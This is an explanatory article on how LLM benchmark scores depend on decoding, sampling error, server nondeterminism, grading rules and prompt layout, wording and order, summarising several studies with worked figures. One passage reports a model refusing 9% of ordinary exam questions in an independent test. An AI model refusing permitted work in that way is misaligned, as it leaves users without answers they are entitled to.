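# What large language models can do reliably, and why small prompt edits change their answers

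## What a test score says about a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and usually train it again to follow instructions. The resulting system can answer questions, write software and work through mathematics. To measure how well it does so, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is normally a single percentage, which people cite in product launches, safety assessments and arguments over what AI can do. How much a score can be trusted depends on how the model produced its answers and what the testers did with them.

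### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given a prompt (all the text supplied to it), the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a marker for the end of the answer. Each pick therefore depends on the prompt and every token picked before it.

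Decoding is the rule for picking each token. Under sampling, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, and lowering a setting called temperature makes the draw favour the most probable tokens more. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Suppose the question is whether 91 is a prime number, and the model gives "no" a probability of 60% and "yes" 40%. The right answer is "no", since 91 is 7 times 13, so the model is right about six times in ten with sampling and every time with greedy decoding.

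The decoding rule alone can change a model's score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes a hypothetical true/false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly varies evenly across questions, from one third to one. Sampling gives an average score of 67%. Greedy decoding gets every question right where that probability is above one half, which is three quarters of them, so the score rises to 75% with no change to the model. Miller advises testers not to lower the temperature just to get steadier scores.

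### From question to score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that works in a typical way. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, on subjects from algebraic topology to classical ballet. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports.

Each question first goes into a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout used for every question on the test. The template here calls for an explanation, then an answer, then the model's confidence from 0% to 100%. A grader then compares the model's output with the answer key. Graders can be people, text-matching programs or hidden software tests. Phan and colleagues used a model judge, a second language model (OpenAI's o3-mini), because it could accept a fraction where the key had a decimal. The last step is to average the marks. The average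 hides which kinds of question the model failed, which ability profiles are meant to show by estimating each ability separately.

Each of these steps involves a choice, and even the last can change the score a great deal. GDP.pdf is a benchmark of 100 professional tasks, such as reconciling figures across financial filings. Its maker, the data company Surge AI, gives credit only when an answer meets every condition on an expert's checklist, and Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of the tasks by that rule. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic instead counted the share of individual conditions met, and got 72.7%. The scoring rule accounts for the gap. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, and Anthropic's own runs scored lower than Surge's by either rule, so its higher figure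 did not come from an easier set-up.

### Capability and reliability

A correct answer can support claims of different strengths. The weakest is that the model got this question right, with this prompt, on this attempt. A stronger claim is that the model is capable of the task, meaning that it can do it with some prompt and set-up. Calling the model reliable means that it nearly always does the task, across repeated attempts and the ordinary range of ways people might ask.

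Evidence about a model's capability is often poor evidence about its reliability, and vice versa. A single success is strong evidence that a model can do a task, if it neither guessed nor recalled the answer. But a model that succeeds only six times in ten is unreliable and will still pass a single trial more often than not. A failure is evidence against reliability, but the model may still be capable of the task.

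Humanity's Last Exam gives an example of the last point. The organisers tested each question on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, before sending it to human reviewers. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed, while a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model answered correctly. About 13,000 questions got through, from more than 70,000 logged attempts. Yet when Phan and colleagues ran the same models on the finished test, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. They attribute this to noise, since a model that misses a question once may answer it correctly the next time, and to lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Reviewers had also revised questions in the meantime, so the wording was not always the same. A lucky guess doesn't show capability either, which is a good reason to ask each question more than once.

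Elicitation means finding the prompt, tools and settings that get the best performance from a model. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, Anthropic fixed a bug in a zoom tool and raised the limit on how much the model could write per turn, then found that it had been under-reporting the score of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. On GDP.pdf, giving Mythos 5 a programming environment and an image-cropping tool raised its score from 72.7% to 87.6%.

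Refusals also make test scores harder to interpret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam in an independent test and still scored 53%. A refusal reflects how the product behaves and is no evidence that the underlying model lacks the knowledge. The article found that Fable 5's standing against other models dropped significantly where testers scored refusals as failures.

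Failed tests cannot refute a claim that a model has a capability, because a better prompt might always exist. The claim that a model cannot do something is therefore useful only with a record of which prompts the testers tried, with what tools, and how much computing they allowed. Testers make the opposite error when they count help as skill. If a prompt contains the solution, a correct answer is not evidence that the model could have found it.

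A model can be highly capable without being consistently reliable. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and the tasks were too few and too easy to establish the upper limit of its abilities. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and METR judged it likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research and development projects lasting several weeks.

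### Sampling error

Even a perfectly run test uses a limited number of questions, and a different set would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller treats the questions on a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger supply of similar ones. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error of that fraction is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 0.018, and the margin is about 3.5 percentage points. The plausible range runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many questions. HumanEval, a well-known coding test, has only 164, and there a score of 80% carries a margin of about 6 points.

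The difference between two models' scores contains the error in both. If each model scores around 80% on its own set of 500 questions, the margin on the difference is about 5 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance. Testers can reduce that margin by giving both models the same questions and comparing their marks on each one. If the two sets of marks have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 3.5 points.

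The simple formula also assumes that questions are independent, which is not true of many benchmarks. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to miss several of them. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions in 588 groups, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large.

Asking a model each question several times makes its score more precise, but only up to a point. In Miller's worked example, answers are marked right or wrong, and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score (the square of its standard error). No number of repeats can cut the variance by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions the testers chose.

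### Why an identical prompt can give different answers

Sampling makes a model's output vary between runs. The output often varies with greedy decoding too, because the most probable token can change from run to run, even though in theory it should stay the same.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the main cause of nondeterminism to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A model's probabilities come from very long sums. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Other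 users' requests can therefore change the last digits of the probabilities behind one person's answer. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can swap their order, and the model then continues the answer from a different token.

The company measured the effect by sending an open Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so a sensible grader would have marked them the same. When the engineers replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new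 routines were slower. In a separate timing test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42, even after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, then built on this work.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that under greedy decoding (temperature 0), changing the batch size or the number or version of the graphics chips produced significantly different responses. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. A rounding difference in an early token could change the rest of the chain and affect accuracy. Temperature 0 therefore does not guarantee that a second laboratory will reproduce a published score exactly, even with the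 same model and prompts.

### How quickly a "cannot" expires

In January 2025, the best score on the full Humanity's Last Exam was 8.0%, by o1. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference, since with 2,500 questions the margin of error is about 1 point for the lower score and under 2 points for the higher one.

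However, Fable 5.2 had tools and ran at its highest effort setting, whereas the 2025 models answered from the prompt alone. For example, in Anthropic's earlier test of Claude Mythos Preview, the model could search the web, fetch pages, run code and use up to 3 million tokens of working, according to a web page summarising the test, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up from such a source.

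Scores without tools show how much of the rise the tools can explain. R&amp;D World (2026), a trade magazine, lists both conditions for several models from the first half of 2026:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |

Tools added 5 to 11 points. The closer comparison with o1's 8.0% is Mythos 5's 59.0%, still a rise of 51 points in about a year and a half. The starting score was also partly artificial. It was low in part because the organisers had removed questions that o1 and its contemporaries could answer, a filter later models did not face. I expect this explains at most a small part of the change.

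Phan and colleagues wrote that models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. They warned that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not, by itself, show an ability to do independent research. "No model can answer these questions" was a fair summary of the results in early 2025, but as a general claim about language models it was out of date within months.

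Even with the conditions and margin of error stated, readers have three reasons to doubt a score. First, it depends on the prompt's wording, and scores from equivalent prompts can differ by more than the gap between competing models. Second, the grading may be unreliable. Anthropic notes that on DRACO, a test of long research reports, the choice of model judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same. Answer keys can also be wrong. In an audit of Humanity's Last Exam by Phan and colleagues, experts disagreed with the key on an estimated 15.4% of the public questions. Third, the model may have seen the questions or their answers in training, which researchers call contamination. A correct answer doesn't show whether this happened, so Phan and colleagues kept a second set of questions private.

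## Changing only the layout of a prompt: the FormatSpread experiments

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of each prompt, and on one task the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model Meta released in 2023, varied by 76 percentage points. Papers that compare language models have usually reported one score per test, from one prompt template. In the early 2020s many did not even print the template, because researchers assumed that a colon or a line break made little difference. The models in the study are now out of date, but its method, FormatSpread, is still useful for measuring prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's answers or scores change under edits that leave the task and the correct answer the same.

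### One question in many layouts

The experiments used few-shot prompts, each containing an instruction, one or five examples with answers, and then a new question with a blank for the answer. This was the usual way to test base models, which only continue text and can pick up a task from examples.

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, a small set of rules for building templates, to vary a prompt's layout without changing its meaning. The basic unit is a field, made up of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields and number the options in a list. The grammar can change the casing of the descriptors, the separators, the spacing between fields, the numbering style (such as digits, letters or Roman numerals) and the brackets or period used with each number. The six numbering styles and six kinds of bracket or period alone give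 36 ways to label the options.

Here is one question in three layouts, adapted from an illustration in the paper. The task is to pick the word that comes first in the sentence.

```
Sentence: The quick brown fox jumps
Choice (A): fox; Choice (B): brown
Answer:

SENTENCE - The quick brown fox jumps
CHOICE [1] - fox; CHOICE [2] - brown
ANSWER -

sentence: The quick brown fox jumps || choice i.: fox || choice ii.: brown || answer:
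```

The correct answer is B in the first layout, 2 in the second and ii in the third. If the instruction mentions the labels, its wording changes to match them.

Two templates count as equivalent if the same rules build them from the same descriptors, so "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". Further restrictions rule out unnatural combinations, such as a line break after each descriptor when the fields share a line. The grammar can reproduce the layouts of more than 100 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of over 1,600 language tasks, so it covers much of what people write. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that it also produces some layouts few people would choose, such as those with double colons.

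### Searching for the best and worst format

Spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across a set of equivalent prompts. If the best of ten formats scores 71% on a task and the worst scores 58%, the spread is 13 points.

Measuring the spread directly with 320 formats and 1,000 questions would take 320,000 model runs for a single task. FormatSpread avoids most of these runs by treating the search as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must decide which arm to pull next. Here each format is an arm, and pulling it means running the model on a few more questions in that format.

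The method keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it gets narrower as the parameters grow. The search, a standard technique called Thompson sampling, then goes as follows:

1. Give every format the same starting curve, centred on the accuracy x of the task's original format. Sclar and colleagues set β to 5 and α to 5x/(1 − x), or to 1.1 if that is larger.
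2. Draw one random number from each format's curve, and choose the format with the highest draw.
3. Run the model on a small batch of questions that it has not yet answered in that format.
4. Add the number of correct answers to that format's α and the number of wrong answers to its β. Return to step 2.

Suppose the original format scores 60%. Every format then starts with α = 7.5 and β = 5. The search tests one format on 20 questions, and the model gets 16 right. That format's parameters become 23.5 and 9, so its estimated accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls from about 13 points to 8. With a second format, the model gets only 8 of 20 right, so that format's estimate falls to 48%.

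In the next round, the first format will usually draw a higher number than the second. But each untried format still has a wide curve and will beat the first format about one time in five. With hundreds of untried formats, one nearly always draws the highest number, so the early batches go mostly to new formats. Later batches concentrate on the few that still look best.

This search uses half the budget. The other half goes to finding the worst format with the same procedure, except that it picks the format with the lowest draw. The counts from the first search carry over, so the format that got 8 out of 20 is already a candidate.

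Sclar and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with simpler methods on 31 tasks. With 51,200 runs of the model per task, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the runs evenly among the formats came within 4 points, and another bandit method came within 11.

Starting from a good format and improving it through small edits works only if similar formats tend to get similar scores. Sclar and colleagues tested this with chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about 33% of chains, which is what three numbers in random order would give.

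### How far the scores moved

The main experiment covered 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, of which 19 were multiple choice and 34 were other classification tasks. It tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of the open model Falcon-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For most of these models, the grader took the allowed answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. The alternative was text matching, in which the model writes its answer and software checks whether the text begins with the right one.

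With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, it was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setup. Spreads were still large for larger models, for models with instruction training, and when prompts had five worked examples instead of one.

For the two most expensive models, Sclar and colleagues used the full search over 320 formats, with one worked example:

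| Model | Median spread | A quarter of tasks exceed | Largest spread | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 17.1 points | 29.2 points | 87.6 points | Probability ranking |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 points | 14.8 points | 56.2 points | Text matching |

These figures are not comparable with the 7.5 points from ten formats, because adding formats can widen a range but never narrow it. Going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. The two rows of the table also use different scoring methods, with GPT-3.5 scored by text matching because OpenAI did not give outsiders the full probabilities. On the other models, text matching produced larger spreads than probability ranking, with medians of 12 to 28 points over ten formats. GPT-3.5's low median under text matching therefore suggests that it was less sensitive to layout.

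The largest changes in accuracy came from very small edits. In one task, the model has to identify which of four kinds of stereotype a short passage concerns. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. On another task, adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%.

Most small layout changes had little effect on accuracy. A single change moved accuracy by 5 points or more in 11% of cases under probability ranking and 24% under text matching. When Sclar and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B with 500 formats on each of 30 tasks, the scores on a typical task had a standard deviation of about 4 points. A randomly chosen layout would normally have scored within a few points of the average, with a small chance of doing much worse. Spread reflects those unlikely cases, so readers who treat it as the typical effect of a layout change will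 overestimate the problem.

The stereotype task also shows that the best layout for a model can change with the scoring rule, even on a single task. Under text matching, the version with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%.

### Why a good format for one model need not suit another

The data give little support for the idea that some layouts are simply clearer than others, which would let testers find the clear ones and use them for every model. Sclar and colleagues took pairs of formats and measured how often the one that was better for one model was also better for a second. The rate was 57% for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B and 61% for Falcon-7B and its instruction-trained version, compared with 50% expected by chance.

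A colon carries no information about the right answer, so any effect it has must come from associations that a particular model learned in training. Those associations differ between models with different training text, or with different amounts of training on the same text. A simple classifier could identify which of ten formats a prompt used from LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before it began to answer, with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks in that test. But no single feature of a layout, such as its casing, reliably predicted a high score.

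Using the same template for every model can therefore be unfair, because the template may happen to suit one of them. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the probability that the other led by at least 2 points with a different format was 0.141. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so sampling error does not explain most of them.

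### Changing the order

Besides layout, a tester has to choose the order of the worked examples. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) had tested the effect of this choice two years earlier, using all 24 possible orders of four examples from a test of sentiment in reviews. Some orders gave accuracy above 85%, while others gave about 50%, which is no better than guessing. In most of the failing prompts, the model predicted one label far too often.

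Good orders did not carry over between models either. One order scored 88.7% with GPT2-XL and 51.6% with the next smaller GPT-2 model. Between two sizes of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the orders' scores was 0.05, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. On the sentiment test, scores varied less with the largest GPT-3, which averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, against 10.7 points for a much smaller version. On a harder task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the largest model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points.

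Adding more examples did not make the GPT-2 models more stable. Later models can take hundreds of examples in one prompt, and research reviewed in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that using that many makes them much less sensitive to order. *Order Matters* (2025) still found that, with fewer examples, order had a significant effect and universally good orders were hard to find.

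Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, shuffled the answer options instead, and reported gaps of about 13 to 75 points for GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. These gaps differ from spreads because the experimenters used the right answers to choose the most helpful or most harmful order for each question separately. The gap is roughly the share of questions that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others. A model that always answered "A" would have a gap of 100 points, but it would score 25% on any four-option test with the correct answers distributed evenly across positions.

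On a logical deduction test, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the original order, about 84% with the worst order and about 97% with the best. On university-level abstract algebra, it scored 57% with the original order, 27% with the worst and 80% with the best. The gap between the best and worst orders was generally wider for InstructGPT, and both models had larger gaps on tests where they made more errors.

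Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, found the same link with another measure. They made small changes to the question text and recorded how often the model's prediction differed from its most common one. Across six models and several kinds of prompt, this rate correlated with accuracy at −0.88. When a trivial edit changes an answer, the model was often already unsure of it.

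### Changing the wording

The largest of these experiments tested paraphrased instructions. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the results by hand, which left roughly 200 valid versions per task. They added 14 tasks with paraphrases that people had written, for a total of 39 tasks and about 6.5 million instances, where an instance is one question given to one model under one instruction. Sixteen of the 20 models were open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and the other four were OpenAI models in a smaller side test.

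To see whether rankings held up, the researchers ranked the models under each paraphrase and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W. It is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking and approaches 0 as the rankings become unrelated. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder tasks from a collection called BIG-bench Hard, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. One model came first under one instruction and ninth under another.

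Agreement may have been higher on the harder tasks partly because every prompt for them included an example of how to present the answer. Those tasks were also tested on a different set of models, so the comparison can't show whether the examples raised agreement.

Changing a single word could greatly affect accuracy. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Some of these tasks have as few as 26 questions, so modest differences could be chance, but chance can't easily explain changes this large. The OpenAI models behaved similarly. For one of them, replacing a comma with a colon in a question about rhymes raised accuracy from 8% to 85%.

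Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum score, checked on fresh questions, for a company that will put every user's text into one fixed template, since it can look for the best one. For a general comparison of models, they recommend the average over many paraphrases. The two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and another open model, Vicuna-13B, tied for first place with a maximum of 74%, but their averages were 17% and 15%.

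### Estimating the whole distribution

Finding the average or maximum score across hundreds of templates directly would take a lot of computation. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which reduces the computation by estimating every template's score from a small sample of runs. This gives an estimate of the full distribution of scores, including the lowest and highest, which are what FormatSpread searches for.

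Picture a table with a row for each template and a column for each question. Each cell is 1 if the model answers correctly with that template and 0 if it doesn't. PromptEval fills in only a few per cent of the cells, chosen so that every template and every question gets about the same number of runs. It then fits a model from educational testing in which each template i has a quality θᵢ and each question j has a difficulty βⱼ:

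probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

If a template has quality 1 and a question has difficulty 0.5, the probability of a correct answer is 62%. For a question of difficulty 2, it drops to 27%. The fitted model predicts a probability for every empty cell, and a template's estimated score is the average of the real results and predictions in its row. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a template has been tested on 10 of them, with 7 correct answers. If the predictions for the other 490 average 62%, the estimate is (7 + 304)/500, or about 62%.

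The method needs fewer runs because it shares information across templates. Each run gives evidence about a question's difficulty, which improves the estimates for every template. More elaborate versions also use features of the templates, such as their punctuation, so that results from one template improve the estimates for similar ones. In tests with 100 templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, the method gave accurate estimates with only as many runs as two ordinary evaluations. Estimating the median took fewer runs than estimating the extremes.

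The formula assumes that a better template is better for every question. This is a simplification, since a layout could easily help with some questions and hurt with others, but the estimates still matched the full results well. PromptEval also doesn't determine which templates belong in the pool, which Polo and colleagues list as its main limitation. An estimate based on a hundred strange layouts would be a poor guide to performance in ordinary use.

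To check the method, the researchers ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Within a single subject, the average spread across templates was around 10 points for most models. Over the whole exam the spread was relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. For most models, different templates did well in different subjects, so the effects largely cancelled out. A small gap between two models on one narrow task is therefore much weaker evidence that one is better than the same gap on a broad benchmark.

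Models that grade other models' answers are also sensitive to prompt wording. Polo and colleagues gave the judge in one benchmark 100 differently worded grading instructions, without changing the prompts for the four models being tested. The four models had similar abilities, and their ranking changed under 36% of the instructions.

### What the early experiments leave open

All these measurements come from models released before 2025, and many from models that had little or no training to follow instructions, so they should not be applied to current systems. However, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented.

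The tasks were also narrow. Sclar and colleagues concentrated on classification because its answers are marked right or wrong, so a change in score very likely reflects a change in performance. They also found high spreads on ten tasks with short written answers, such as giving the second letter of a word. Scores for sentence-length answers varied too, but some of that variation may be noise in the automatic measures of text quality. The experiments left out tasks with very long instructions or inputs. Their prompts always included worked examples, whereas most people today type a request without any.

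A further doubt is that ranking the allowed answers by probability always selects one of them, even when the model would have written something else if allowed to answer freely. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) challenges results that rely on this kind of scoring. Text matching also has a weakness, because it can mark a correct answer wrong for its form. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-trained models and found that differences in accuracy between layouts depended strongly on whether the scoring software could read the answer.

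## Regrading the answers: how much of the sensitivity belongs to the model

The FormatSpread experiments used rigid graders throughout, so they could not fully separate wrong answers from right answers that the grader marked wrong. The main experiment in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) addresses this by keeping the prompts and changing the grader.

### The same prompts with two graders

The researchers tested four small open models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). All seven were trained to follow instructions, but none was a reasoning model. Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests, two at school level (ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA) and one at graduate level (GPQA Diamond). The other three used questions about stories, competition mathematics problems and short factual questions.

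Each benchmark had 12 templates. One multiple-choice template specified the reply format "I have chosen option [choice]". Another numbered the options instead of lettering them and ended with "Response:".

On the multiple-choice tests, the rigid grader used probability ranking, as in most of the FormatSpread runs. On the stories, it counted overlapping words, so "Fifty years" earned half marks where the answer key had "50 years". The other grader was a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each written response with the key. Only the judge graded the questions of fact, because no rule-based grader was available for them.

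Under the rigid grader, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, chance level with four options, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points over the 12 templates. With the judge, accuracy averaged 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. A likely explanation is that some templates called for a whole sentence. The model would then begin with a word such as "I", and the probabilities of the bare letters at that point are a poor guide to which option it would choose.

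The judge also made the ranking of the four open models steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Rigid grader | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The ranking on GPQA was still unreliable. The figure from the judge's grading rose to 0.90 when the three commercial models were included, probably because they were well ahead of the open models on every template. A stable ranking of very unequal models does little to help someone choose between two similar ones.

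Well-designed rules can grade answers as well as a judge. The mathematics grader, which simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, produced rankings as steady as the judge's (0.96 for both). Poor rules also cause problems outside question answering. For example, defective software tests can reject a working program.

Newer models might be more stable than the ones in the early experiments, so the researchers regraded answers from two older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Much of the instability in that generation therefore also came from grading. This makes the largest spreads in the FormatSpread results harder to attribute to the model alone, but it doesn't overturn those results, which came from different tasks and layouts and mostly from base models.

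### When a steady score hides changing answers

A model's average score can stay the same across templates even when its individual answers change. Suppose a model gets only questions 1 to 80 of a 100-question test right with template A, and only questions 21 to 100 right with template B. It scores 80% both times, so the spread is zero, but 40 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Changes in individual answers are especially hard to see in the total score of a long test. If every rewording of a 1,000-question test turned half the answers into independent coin tosses, the number of correct answers among those 500 would have a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.25), or about 11. The total score would typically move by only about 1 percentage point.

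*Flaw or Artifact?* includes three students' grades for one model's responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2's result was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC questions and 80% of the OpenbookQA questions, but only 52% of the GPQA questions. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure was 88% for factual questions, 68% for math questions and 66% for questions about stories. The math templates differed in their worked examples as well as their wording.

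Nearly half the GPQA questions had at least one template that changed whether the answer was correct, so the researchers' conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness describes ARC fairly but GPQA poorly. With a sample of only fifty questions, the margin of error is about 14 points for the GPQA figure and 10 for the ARC one, but the two ranges do not overlap. GPQA was also much harder for a model of this size, which fits the earlier finding that trivial edits mostly change answers the model was unsure of.

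Requiring the same result 12 times is a strict standard, however. The paper also reports a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of 0.67 on GPQA. With only two possible marks, that value implies that two templates disagreed on at most about 16% of questions on average. A user who rephrases a hard question once would therefore usually get the same result, but one who tries a dozen phrasings has a good chance of seeing it change.

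Both figures miss changes from one wrong option to another, because the mark stays the same. They may also include a few changes caused by rounding differences on the server rather than by the wording, since the researchers did not repeat identical prompts. No template did much better than the others overall, so most of the changes must come from particular combinations of template and question.

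### Typos, padding and newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of edits. Its main experiment used six multiple-choice benchmarks and eight models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, three Llama models and three Qwen3 models. Some edits introduced typos, deleted small words or inserted stray spaces. Others added five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt, or added a persona or an emotional phrase. GPT-4o also paraphrased the questions.

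The table shows average accuracy on the original questions and the change in percentage points under four of the edits, in prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Original | Typos | Runs of extra spaces | Quotation marks at both ends | Changed sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | −9.3 | −4.5 | −0.8 | −5.7 |
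| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −1.5 | −4.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −5.5 | −6.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −9.4 | −21.6 | +1.8 |

Romanou and colleagues' headline figure is a drop of up to about 21%, which matches the result for Llama-3.1-8B when quotation marks were added. The objection in *Flaw or Artifact?* applies here too, because the grader again followed a rigid rule. The prompt told models to put their chosen letter inside a marked tag, and software read only the tag. With quotation marks added, Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.9%, about what random guessing would give. In prompts with worked examples, the same edit lowered its score from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below random guessing. A model that was only confused about the science would not do that badly, so many of its responses probably contained no answer the software could read. Failing to follow the format is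 a real fault, but it is a different one from not knowing the answer.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are more informative about strong models. Paraphrasing lowered its score by less than half a point, and typos lowered it by about 4 points. The typos were severe, since the default setting gave every word a 50% chance of containing one. GPT-5 was the exception among these models, losing about 5 points with each kind of paraphrase. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with resampling of the six benchmarks giving a range from 0.7 to 12.4 points for its worst paraphrase. GPT-5 also scored below Qwen3-32B before any edit, so its restricted reasoning or unreadable answers may already have been lowering its score.

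Writing out its reasoning helped Claude only a little. In a separate analysis of typos, deleted words and extra spaces, its score dropped by an average of 2.8 points without written reasoning and 2.4 points with it. That analysis excluded questions where the software could not extract an answer. The same edits lowered scores by 4.3 to 6.5 points in the main results, which suggests that failed extraction explains part of the larger drop, although the two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently.

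Romanou and colleagues also look at individual answers, by dividing up the variance in a model's marks. Each answer gets a mark of 1 or 0, and the variance of all the marks has two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

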